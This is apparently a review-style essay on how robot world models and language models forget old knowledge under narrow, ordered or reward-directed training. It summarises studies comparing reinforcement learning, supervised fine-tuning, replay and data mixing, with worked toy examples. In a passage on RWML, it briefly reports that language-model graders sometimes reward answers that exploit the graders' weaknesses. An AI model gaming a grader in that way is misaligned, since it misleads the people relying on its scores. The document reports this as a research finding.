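Chen and colleagues mapped where three agents went in the small maze across a million steps. The agent that earned reward only for reaching the goal kept to a few routes and left parts of the maze unvisited. The other two, which earned some or all of their reward for exploring, spread their visits much more evenly.

The narrowing can grow as an agent improves, because a good agent repeats what works. Chen and colleagues split the experience of trained agents into an early half and a late half. They then trained new agents on the early half, the late half, or an equally large mixture of the two. Agents trained only on the late half, which was mostly successful experience, did worse than agents trained on the mixture, and their world models had a higher loss. However, the team measured each model's loss along the routes its own agent took, so the models were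 tested on different data.

Reward doesn't have to narrow experience. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Latyshev and Panov, 2023) reviews agents that earn reward for improving their own world models. Such an agent may earn reward where its model predicts badly, where the model has just learned a lot, or where several copies of the model make different predictions.

Disagreement between copies of a model can reveal forgetting. Suppose the robot has three copies of its crash predictor, with weights of (1, 1), (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5). All of them correctly predict a noise of 2 for a falling glass. After training on cushions, the first weight of each copy drops to 0, and the copies predict 1, 1.5 and 0.5. A robot rewarded for visiting situations where the copies disagree would now have a reason to go back to the glass. If the copies had started with identical weights,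 they would all give the same wrong answer.

However, a reward for exploration has to compete with the reward for the task. When Chen and colleagues combined the two, the best weight for exploration was 0.5 in a running task for a four-legged body and 0.9 in the maze, so no single weight suits every task. A household robot that explores may also do things its owner doesn't want, such as pushing glasses off the counter. Rewarding an agent for one task is therefore likely to narrow its experience, but this isn't true of reward in general.

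### How long a fact waits for rehearsal

Suppose a world model trains on batches of 1,024 samples, and one sample in 10,000 shows a falling glass. The model then trains on a falling glass about once every 10 batches. If the policy learns to avoid the edge of the counter and the rate drops to one in 10 million, the average gap grows to about 9,800 batches.

The cost of the longer gap depends on how far the prediction drifts in the meantime. Suppose training on other things lowers the predicted noise by d per batch, and each rehearsal removes a fraction c of the error. With G batches between rehearsals, the error just before each rehearsal eventually settles at

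d × G / c.

If d is 0.00001 and c is 0.1, the error is 0.001 for a gap of 10 batches and 0.98 for a gap of 9,800. The second error is about half the true noise. If the drift goes up and down at random, much of it cancels, so the longer gap makes the typical error about 31 times larger instead of 980 times.

Mixing in a little of the original data greatly shortens the gap between appearances of the fact. If a tenth of every batch comes from that data, where the fact appears once in 10,000 samples, the model trains on it about once every 98 batches.

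An agent can also rehearse part of what it knows about an object without encountering that object. A falling plate trains many of the same weights as a falling glass, so a robot that often drops things will stay good at predicting how objects fall. It gets less practice at predicting what is specific to glass, such as how it shatters.

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that forgetting depends on which situations an agent rehearses. The agent first learned the dungeon game *NetHack* by imitating an expert program, and was then trained further on reward. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle deep in the dungeon, gives no immediate reward but unlocks useful equipment. With reward training alone, the agent lost its skill at the puzzle.

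The team then tried two penalties for departing from the original policy, both based on KL divergence. One compared the old and new policies in situations the agent was currently encountering. At first those situations included no Sokoban, and the agent struggled to keep the skill. The other compared the policies in situations from the expert's games, so the agent kept rehearsing the puzzle and retained the skill better. Yet the first penalty gave the higher overall score, so an agent can score higher than another while retaining less of a skill that brings no immediate reward.

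### When the weights stop moving

A model that has fitted a narrow stream of data has little left to learn from it. Once the crash predictor has fitted the falling cushion, for example, its weights stop changing, and training on more cushions causes no further forgetting. This is a serious objection to the idea that narrow experience keeps eroding old knowledge.

Real streams rarely allow a perfect fit, though. A flickering television keeps producing errors, and every change in the policy brings new situations. The training algorithm also matters. Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent, divides the running average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's typical recent size, so a small but steady gradient can move a weight about as far as a large one. A variant called AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.01,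 a weight that receives no gradient falls to 37% of its value after a million steps.

A narrow stream can also cause severe forgetting before the model has fitted it. In *Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients*, Han, Gokay and colleagues (2025) took an image network trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, and trained it further, without any reward, on a 110-minute video of a walk through Venice. The video was played from beginning to end, and each batch moved only about half a second further through it. The network's nearest-neighbour accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs fell from 74.4% to 1.8%.

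The danger to a world model may be smaller than this collapse suggests. The method trains one network to match the output of another, and two networks can match perfectly by giving the same output for every image. A world model that has to predict the next frame can't succeed that way.

Han and colleagues reduced the damage by removing the part of each gradient that repeats the recent ones. With this change, accuracy on ImageNet after the Venice video was 51.8%. In the crash predictor, every gradient from the cushion points in the same direction, so the method would take one step and then stop. The predictor would then give a noise of 1.9 for the glass, which is nearly right, and 0.9 for the cushion, which is still badly wrong. The method may therefore prevent some forgetting simply because the model learns less, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the method also improved learning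 in most of the team's other tests.

### Unvisited facts and unrewarded facts

The argument's steps are about facts the agent does not encounter, but its conclusion is about facts that make no difference to reward, which are a different set. The robot sees the living-room carpet all day, so its world model keeps training on the carpet's colour even though the colour does not affect its reward. The robot may also go a long time without encountering something that matters a great deal to its reward.

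Wołczyk and colleagues found losses of this second kind. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, they first trained an agent on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then on the whole game from the first room. While the agent was learning the early rooms, its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached Room 7 again, but never returned to its original level.

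They also trained a simulated robot arm on a sequence of four stages, the last two of which it could already do. After 100,000 steps, its success rate on the final stage, pushing an object around a wall, had fallen to zero. Further reward training then gave about the same results as training a new agent from scratch. When the agent rehearsed its old behaviour on stored situations, it completed all four stages in 80% of attempts.

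The agents needed both skills to complete the whole task, but forgot them because they had stopped practising them. The experiments measured policies, so they are only indirect evidence about world models. But they suggest that the argument should instead conclude that a world model first forgets facts the agent no longer encounters, whether or not those facts are tied to reward.

Reward may then affect which facts the agent relearns. Chen and colleagues describe how agents that gather their own data can correct themselves. If the world model wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, the policy tends to go there, and the new experience corrects the model. But if a robot earns reward only for cushions, a wrong prediction about the sound of breaking glass doesn't lead it to the experience that would correct the error. If the robot forgot both that sound and where the cushions are kept, it could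 therefore relearn the cushions' location soon but not the sound until its reward changes.

This self-correction can also fail for facts that affect reward. If the model wrongly predicts a low reward in the hall, the robot has no reason to go there and collect the data that would correct the prediction.

### Breadth, order and reward

Deployment usually differs from pretraining in how broad the data is, what order it comes in, and whether reward determines what the agent experiences. Comparing ordinary pretraining with a working robot changes all three at once, but the following examples separate them.

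| Source of data | Breadth | Order | Directed by reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from a thousand homes, shuffled | Broad | Shuffled | No |
| The same video, one home at a time | Broad | Sequential | No |
| A fixed camera in one living room | Narrow | Sequential | No |
| A robot tidying that living room | Narrow | Sequential | Yes |
| A robot earning reward for novelty in a thousand homes | Broad | Sequential | Yes |

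Broader data protects a fact only if it includes that fact. Suppose the crash predictor has a third feature, which is 1 if an object lands on a hard floor. A falling glass has input (1, 1, 1), and weights of ⅔ each correctly predict a noise of 2. If the robot then sees cushions fall only on carpet, with input (1, 0, 0), the first weight drops to 0 and the predicted noise of the glass falls to 1.33. If it also sees cushions fall on hard floors, the third weight drops to 0 too, and the prediction for the glass falls to 0.67. The broader data causes more forgetting because it changes more weights without including a falling glass. The facts don't conflict, since weights of (0, 2, 0) would fit every example.

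Wołczyk and colleagues similarly report that forgetting got worse as the set of newly trained situations grew. Training an agent further in a hundred living rooms instead of one could therefore make it forget more about kitchens if none of the new homes had a kitchen.

### The same data in a different order

Even broad data can leave a long gap between rehearsals if it isn't shuffled. Suppose a billion samples include 100,000 falling glasses. In shuffled data, the model sees a glass fall about every 10 batches. If the falling glasses are all in kitchen footage that makes up the first tenth of the data, the model then trains for about 880,000 batches without seeing a glass fall.

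Researchers often test for forgetting by comparing training on shuffled data with training on sorted data. *Online Continual Learning for Embedded Devices* (2022) presents the same photographs of places either fully shuffled or one category at a time, and no reward determines either order. It notes that models prone to catastrophic forgetting typically do well with shuffled images but struggle with sorted ones.

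Han and colleagues measured a subtler effect of order on two large collections of short videos, Something-Something V2 and Kinetics-400. They trained new networks to fill in hidden parts of each video, then tested how well a simple classifier could recognise actions from the networks' internal codes. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent.

| Order of training | Something-Something V2 | Kinetics-400 |
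|---|---|---|
| Shuffled clips | 19.0 | 20.3 |
| All clips from one video, then the next video | 16.4 | 19.3 |
| One clip from each of 512 videos, then the next clip from each | 9.5 | 18.7 |

The last two rows use the same clips, so only their arrangement can explain the difference between 16.4 and 9.5. In the last row, each batch is varied but closely resembles the one before it, so successive gradients tend to point the same way. The effect was much smaller on Kinetics-400. The networks started from scratch, so the scores measure learning rather than forgetting.

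Careful training can overcome part of this problem. In *Learning from One Continuous Video Stream*, Carreira, King and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 24 hours of video in order, without shuffling or a replay buffer. Momentum, which carries each weight change over into later steps, made learning worse. Updating the weights less often, such as every 2.5 seconds of video, improved predictions on other videos but slowed adaptation to the current one.

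Pretraining on shuffled video to predict future frames helped a great deal. With these changes, a network that learned from the continuous stream predicted other videos as well as a standard network that learned from the same stream in shuffled order, and it predicted the training stream better. Order may still have mattered, because the two networks also had different pretraining and different versions of gradient descent. Carreira and colleagues asked whether a network could learn from such a stream at all, and deliberately did not study forgetting.

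### Broader data of the same size

Several experiments vary the breadth of a world model's data while keeping the amount roughly equal. They show that a model trained on narrow data predicts poorly, though they don't measure forgetting.

In the largest study, Chen and colleagues trained DreamerV3 on 31 tasks, including walking, handling objects and playing small video games. As in the maze, agents that learned from recordings of another agent pursuing a task often strayed into unfamiliar situations and did worse than the agent that made the recordings. In one unfamiliar part of the maze, the model reconstructed an image with the ball near the goal when the ball was actually far away.

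Pure exploration data covered more situations and generally reduced the problem. But with a fixed number of steps, covering more situations means visiting each one less often, and many of them are irrelevant to the task. On two difficult tasks, four-legged running and pick-and-place, agents trained on pure exploration data did much worse than agents trained on task data.

Broad data can help the model without helping the policy, as in Reacher Hard, where an arm has to reach a small target. An agent trained on recordings of pure exploration did much worse than the agent that had collected them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recordings contained too little reward to learn from. In a version where the agent received joint positions instead of images, the world model's loss stayed low even though the agent did badly.

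A small amount of well-chosen experience filled many of the gaps left by task-directed recordings. Chen and colleagues trained agents on such recordings, then let them collect new data whenever the model's loss on the agent's own routes exceeded 1.35 times its loss on the recordings. The new data averaged only 5.67% of the size of the recordings, but it restored performance to about the level of agents that had gathered all their own experience.

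Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) compared broader and narrower data more directly in *Beyond Validation Loss*. They first trained robot policies to imitate demonstrations. Late in that training, a policy could lose the ability to succeed from some difficult starting positions, even with many attempts, while its average success held steady or improved. They called the earlier policy's wider range of successes its coverage.

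They then trained two world models for each of two simulated tasks. Both models trained on the same 200 demonstrations. One also trained on 1,000 attempts by the earlier, broader policy, and the other on 1,000 attempts by the later, narrower one. Both sets included failed attempts. Both models used the same frozen image encoder, so they represented images in the same way. On separate test episodes, the model trained on broader data had lower prediction error one, two and three steps ahead on both tasks.

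The differences were small. Two steps ahead, the errors were 0.1033 and 0.1059 when threading an object through a hole, and 0.1275 and 0.1291 when putting away a mug. In a similar test with a real robot pushing a block, 200 attempts by the broader policy gave a video model about 1.1 decibels better image quality than 200 by the narrower one, which is a roughly 22% lower mean squared error.

Reward did not narrow these policies, since the later one had only imitated the same demonstrations for longer. The results of Chen and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues also show gaps in learning, not forgetting, because neither study tested whether later training made an old prediction worse.

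Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, found larger effects in a video model for a robot arm. They compared six hours each of human demonstrations, free play by a human operator, and play by the robot itself. During its own play, the robot followed varied instructions from a language model, such as to push or stack an object. The table shows the visual difference between the model's predicted video and the real video, measured by LPIPS (lower is better).

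| What happened in the test clip | Human demonstrations | Human play | Robot play |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeded | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 |
| It missed its grasp | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 |
| An object slid | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.077 |
| An object slipped | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.078 |
| An object changed shape | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| Objects collided | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 |

Models trained on the three kinds of data predicted success about equally well, but those trained on robot play predicted failures and collisions better. A model trained on demonstrations often showed the robot succeeding when it had failed. A household robot whose recordings contain only safe landings might likewise predict that a falling glass will land intact.

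Breadth probably explains only part of robot play's advantage. The test clips came from other robot policies, whose movements may be more like the robot's play than like a human operator's. When Yin and colleagues used the video models to estimate how often various policies would succeed, the model trained on human play did worst, and its predictions were often blurry. They suggest that variety can hurt if it doesn't match what the policies do. A thousand videos of factory machinery might do less to preserve the robot's knowledge of the kitchen than a few videos of kitchens.

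### An experiment that would isolate reward

None of these studies isolates the effect of reward on what a world model forgets. To do that, researchers could start with one world model, pretrained on shuffled recordings from many homes, and a list of facts that it predicts well. They would then train copies of the model on equal amounts of new data from different sources.

| Copy | New training data |
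|---|---|
| A | The experience of a robot that earns reward for picking up cushions, in order |
| B | The experience of a robot in the same home that earns reward for putting away glasses, in order |
| C | The experience of a robot that earns no reward and follows random routes in that home, with the same coverage as A |
| D | The data from A, shuffled |
| E | New recordings from many homes, shuffled |
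| F | The recordings from E, one home at a time |

Comparing A with C would show the effect of reward when breadth and the kind of order are the same. Comparing D with E would show the effect of breadth when both are shuffled, and comparing E with F would show the effect of order alone. As a further check, if reward determines what the model keeps, A should lose more facts about glasses and B more facts about cushions. A difference in how hard the facts are to remember could not produce that pattern, because each set is relevant to one robot and irrelevant to the other.

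All the copies would need the same loss, with no reward term, so that reward could affect them only through the data. The main test should leave out replay, and a second round could add it. The researchers would measure the error on each fact before, during and after the new training, much as DRAGO's maps compared predictions across a gridworld. They would also retrain each copy briefly to see which facts it had lost completely.

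Counting how often each fact appeared in the new data would be just as important. If the robot forgot equally common facts at the same rate in A and C, reward would seem to matter only because it changes what the robot encounters. The owner could then protect the robot's knowledge of glass by sending it back to the kitchen now and then, or by mixing in old recordings, while still rewarding it only for cushions.

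## What do language models show about forgetting under reward and under prediction?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge and varied collection of text. They then train it on narrower tasks, and standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding show what it forgets. A robot that learns from a thousand homes and then trains in one living room also moves from broad to narrow training, but what it forgets is much harder to measure. Researchers can also use language models to compare training on reward with training on prediction, starting from the same model.

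Researchers usually compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on questions with written answers, which raises the probability of every token in those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes those with high reward more likely.

### Reinforcement learning usually forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. They measured forgetting by testing the language model on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers. Because settings such as the learning rate affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and dozens with supervised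 fine-tuning, then compared the best trade-offs from each method. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while scores on the old ones hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar new-task scores only by losing old abilities, and in mathematics even small gains came with a large loss.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in four models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The table shows results for the two largest. Each cell gives the gain on the new task, then the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement. GRPO is the reinforcement-learning method.

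| Model and new task | Supervised: gain / loss | GRPO: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

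Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the best predictor of forgetting, among those they tested, was the KL divergence between the original model and the fine-tuned one, measured only on questions from the new task. This divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models, and 96% in a small network that learned to tell odd digits from even ones after learning to recognise clothing. The size of the weight changes was a much weaker predictor, explaining 34% to 58% in the small network, depending on how they measured it. If this relationship held for world models, a developer could estimate how much a robot had forgotten about kitchens without any kitchen footage.

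### Why a model's own answers protect it

Suppose the robot's language model completes "The glass fell and" with "shattered" 60% of the time, "broke" 10% and "bounced" 30%. The first two are correct. If training samples the model's own completions and keeps only the correct ones, the model moves towards 86% "shattered" and 14% "broke", which preserves their six-to-one ratio. If it instead learns from written examples that always use "broke", it moves towards 100% "broke". Both new models would always complete the sentence correctly, but the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is about 0.36 in the first case and 2.30 in the second.

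Data that the current model produces is called on-policy. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that keeping only a model's correct answers gives a distribution of answers closer to the original than any other that is always correct. Under some further conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward also ends at the closest always-correct distribution that the model can represent. The proof uses KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, although in the small network the two directions predicted it almost equally well.

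Reward itself doesn't seem to protect against forgetting. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. Another method, which learned from both right and wrong answers written by others, caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning. In the digit network, supervised training on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

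Chen and colleagues tested how fresh the model's own answers have to be. Forgetting was still severe when the original model wrote the answers once, before training, but writing new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented this. They also removed GRPO's penalty on KL divergence from the original model, which made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Such a penalty can matter more for other agents. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Video PreTraining, an agent that had learned from recorded behaviour, collapsed after some initial progress when its developers removed the penalty. The developers attributed the collapse to forgetting.

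### Where reinforcement learning forgets too

In one case that Chen and colleagues simulated, supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The researchers represented the model's old knowledge and the new task as two separate peaks in a probability distribution, and the model as a single bell curve that had to leave the old peak to reach the new one. For the same gain on the new task, the curve's overlap with the old peak fell by 0.64 with supervised training and by 0.70 with reinforcement learning. Supervised training stretched the curve across both peaks, while reinforcement learning moved it away from the old one.

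The result reversed when the model had a second peak that the old task didn't need. Reinforcement learning moved that peak to the new task and left the old one nearly intact, while supervised training took probability from the old peak and lost 0.12 of the overlap. But when the new task was far from the spare peak, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting.

A large pretrained model probably has something like spare peaks for most new tasks, but a small world model trained for one home may not. Results with robots fit this idea. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that large robot models forgot little when they learned tasks one after another by reinforcement learning. It also reports that on-policy data alone did not explain the low forgetting, which also required the large pretrained model and a low-rank adapter.

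KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting less reliably than the first results suggested. Across Chen and colleagues' experiments, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52. Their smallest Llama model had a lower divergence when it learned general-knowledge questions from its own earlier answers than when it learned from a larger model's answers (39.3 against 48.4), but it lost more on other tasks (34.6 points against 28.9). *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though each comparison had only six data points.

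Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, give a reason to expect such failures. Forgetting depends on how the model's behaviour changes on old tasks, and its behaviour on the new task reveals this only if the tasks are similar. They proved that

loss of average reward on an old task ≤ B × √(H × D / 2),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. The guarantee is demanding. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, D must stay below 0.00002 to ensure a loss of at most 0.1. And measuring D for the kitchen requires kitchen inputs.

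They then trained a model with 4 billion weights on five recent image-and-text tasks, one after another, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts. With GRPO, average accuracy on these tasks fell from 59.3% just after training on each one to 48.5% after all five. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. On unrelated benchmarks, the original model averaged 59.5%, the GRPO model 53.1% and the supervised model 44.9%. Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting, but the loss was no longer negligible.

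The remedy, which resembles synaptic intelligence, penalises later changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. It reached a final accuracy of 67.3% on the five tasks, compared with 55.9% for the best ordinary reinforcement-learning method. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered.

### A lower learning rate

Joshi, Srebro and Malach argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026) that much of the forgetting attributed to supervised fine-tuning comes from choosing settings for new-task performance alone. When a model with 7 billion weights learned to use tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the new-task score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on old tasks. They also repeated the Llama 8B general-knowledge experiment, the worst case for supervised training in Chen and colleagues'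 table. With different settings, supervised training matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting.

Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate, but the model learned less. Smaller batches may explain the difference, because they give the model more updates in each pass through the data. This criticism applies less to the *RL's Razor* comparison, because it covered dozens of settings for each method.

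Joshi and colleagues' results show that supervised training need not cause much forgetting, but on-policy training kept an advantage on the hardest task, answering bar-exam questions. The on-policy method there was self-distillation, applied to answers the model wrote itself. When they allowed at most 3 points of forgetting, supervised training gained 7.3 points and self-distillation gained 18.5.

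Most of the losses were on tests where the model has to write something, such as code or a mathematical solution. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge stayed fairly stable. Some of what these papers call forgetting may therefore be difficulty producing a usable answer, while the facts are still in the weights.

Joshi and colleagues had to test old abilities directly to find which settings would cause severe forgetting, because neither the size of the weight changes nor the training loss predicted it. Testing three of the nine abilities led to the same choice of settings as testing all nine. A robot's developers might also be able to check only a small set of old predictions, provided it represents the others well.

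### Predictions are not on-policy in the same way

A robot that learns from its own actions might seem to have the protection of on-policy data. Its policy may, but its world model usually doesn't. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, a language agent tries its own actions and learns to predict what each one leads to. The loss is

L = −Σ log p(s′ | s, a),

where s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the text that the environment returns. The agent chose the action, but the environment wrote the text. This is ordinary supervised training on tokens that the model might never have produced itself. PaW and DGS-WM train on the environment's text too, although they select which parts the model learns.

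DreamerV3 is in a similar position, because its world model learns from what the robot observed instead of from the best of its own predictions. We can therefore infer little about such a world model's predictions from the evidence that reinforcement learning protects old abilities, even if reward determines the robot's actions.

Supervised prediction also teaches the model the environment's exact wording. A simulator might always write "You hear glass break" where the model would have written "The glass shatters". Learning the simulator's phrase changes the weights without adding a new fact. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple linear classifier that fitting a new task's style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers and disrupt old predictions, even when every example is correct. Reinforcement learning avoids this effect if the classifier starts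 with no preference between styles and the gradients are exact, but real training meets neither condition exactly.

Supervised prediction can help an agent. Zhang and colleagues trained agents first on prediction and then on expert actions, and these agents did better in eight environments than agents trained only on expert actions. The main results measure task success, so they don't show what the models forgot.

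### Learning to predict from reward

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) compares the two ways of learning to predict. Its method, RWML, records what happens after each of the agent's actions. The model then reasons about an action and writes a prediction of the next observation. A separate network converts the prediction and the real observation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The reward is 1 if the two lists are close enough and 0 otherwise, so a correct prediction can still count if it uses different words. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the model on this reward.

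A second model learned from the same records by supervised prediction. On household tasks in ALFWorld, the original model succeeded in 13.0% of attempts, the supervised model in 2.8% and the RWML model in 32.6%. On customer-service tasks, with a different starting model, the rates in the same order were 31.9%, 27.9% and 38.8%.

The paper also tested what the ALFWorld models had forgotten. The table gives scores in percent.

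| Test | Original model | After supervised prediction | After RWML |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 77.3 | 67.2 | 74.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 71.3 | 68.4 | 69.3 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 75.4 | 71.6 | 75.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 91.7 | 90.5 | 91.3 |
| Advanced science (GPQA-Diamond) | 32.8 | 25.3 | 28.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 19.2 | 15.4 | 16.5 |

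Scores on these tests fell by an average of 4.9 points with supervised prediction and 1.9 with RWML. After training on customer service, they fell by 1.3 and 0.5 points. In both cases, RWML caused less than half as much forgetting as supervised prediction.

The two models differed in whether they reasoned first, as well as in the source of their predictions. The RWML model reasoned before each prediction, while the supervised model wrote the observation immediately. Training may therefore have made the supervised model less likely to reason, which would hurt it on tests that require long answers. The paper doesn't report tuning the supervised model's learning rate to limit forgetting, so Joshi and colleagues' criticism could apply here too.

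The drop to 2.8% also looks temporary. After further reinforcement learning on the tasks themselves, the model trained by supervised prediction reached 80.4%, almost the same as a model with no prediction training (81.0%). The RWML model reached 87.9%. Supervised prediction apparently disrupted the agent's behaviour without destroying the knowledge behind it.

RWML can also fail badly. About 43% of the ALFWorld model's actions during data gathering were invalid. Without a filter to remove most of the easily predicted outcomes, these failed actions dominated training and the success rate fell to 2.9%. When another language model graded the predictions on a sliding scale, the success rate was 3.6%. The paper reports that such graders sometimes reward answers that exploit their weaknesses.

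Rewarding a model for matching the outcome also creates a problem that supervised prediction avoids. If a falling glass breaks nine times in ten, an accurate model should give breaking a probability of 0.9, and supervised training pushes the model toward that value. But a model that predicts breaking with probability q matches the outcome with probability 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q, which is highest when q is 1. The reward therefore pushes the model to ignore the rarer outcome. RWML's KL penalty works against this, but the reported tests don't show whether it is enough, or whether the models still predict old environments correctly.

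### How much broad data to mix in

The simplest way to limit forgetting under supervised prediction is to keep training on some of the old data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a formula for a model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. If a fraction λ of the training data comes from the old behaviour, the best-fitting model shows that behaviour a fraction λ of the time. For example, a model trained with 10% old data shows the old behaviour 10% of the time, and a model trained without old data never shows it.

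A robot can often do better than this, because it can see whether a glass or a cushion is falling. In the crash predictor with two weights, the prediction for glass eventually recovers with any share of glass examples, since weights of (0, 2) fit both facts. The share determines how far the prediction drops before recovering and how long the recovery takes. The runs in the table start from weights of (1, 1), use a step size of 0.1, and average each gradient over the mixture.

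| Share of glass examples | Lowest predicted noise for the glass | Steps until the prediction is back at 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | Never |
| 1% | 1.05 | About 2,300 |
| 10% | 1.29 | About 255 |
| 50% | 1.72 | About 78 |

One percent of old data makes recovery possible here but hardly reduces the initial loss. A robot that trains only briefly in each new room would need a larger share of old data or a lower learning rate.

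The right percentage of pretraining data to mix into fine-tuning varies from case to case. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) fits formulas to the forgetting of language models on different kinds of text. Models forgot more when the new text was unlike their pretraining data, and mixing in pretraining data helped most in those cases. An English Wikipedia dataset, for example, was closer to the pretraining data than a dataset of mathematics problems. A percentage of old data that works for a robot moving between similar kitchens may therefore be too small for one that starts working in a garden. Mixing in pretraining data could also improve the language models' predictions on new examples of the fine-tuning text, especially in small models, probably because it reduced overfitting.

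Forgetting can also depend on whether the model wrote the old data it replays. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that replay buffers usually store reference answers the model did not write, and proposes filling them with answers the model generates itself (on-policy data). This reduced forgetting in all three language models tested, which had 7 to 8 billion weights. A world model that replayed its own predictions would have the same weakness as generative replay.

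### Broad prompts with random rewards

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model trains on varied questions but gets no useful feedback. They gave each answer a random reward between 0 and 1. One group of OLMo 3 models trained on 10,000 questions of many kinds, and another on 100 mathematics questions.

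When trained on the broad questions, a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning collapsed on mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions after about 400 steps. Its probabilities also spread over many more possible answers. When trained on the narrow questions, its score on school mathematics, the subject it was practising, fell from 86% to about 32%, but general knowledge dropped only from about 65% to 62% and following instructions from 79% to 77%.

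Clay and colleagues explain that random rewards on varied questions eventually reinforce any answer to any question. On a narrow set of questions, random rewards tend to reinforce the answers the model already prefers, which can help if those answers are good. A Qwen model that was already strong at mathematics improved after random rewards on 100 mathematics questions. The narrow set also had a hundredth as many questions as the varied set and repeated each one more often, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

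All of these models learned from their own answers, so on-policy data didn't protect them either. The experiment doesn't contradict the case for mixing in old data, because the broad set had questions but no reliable information about which answers were right, while a robot's recordings from many kitchens have both.
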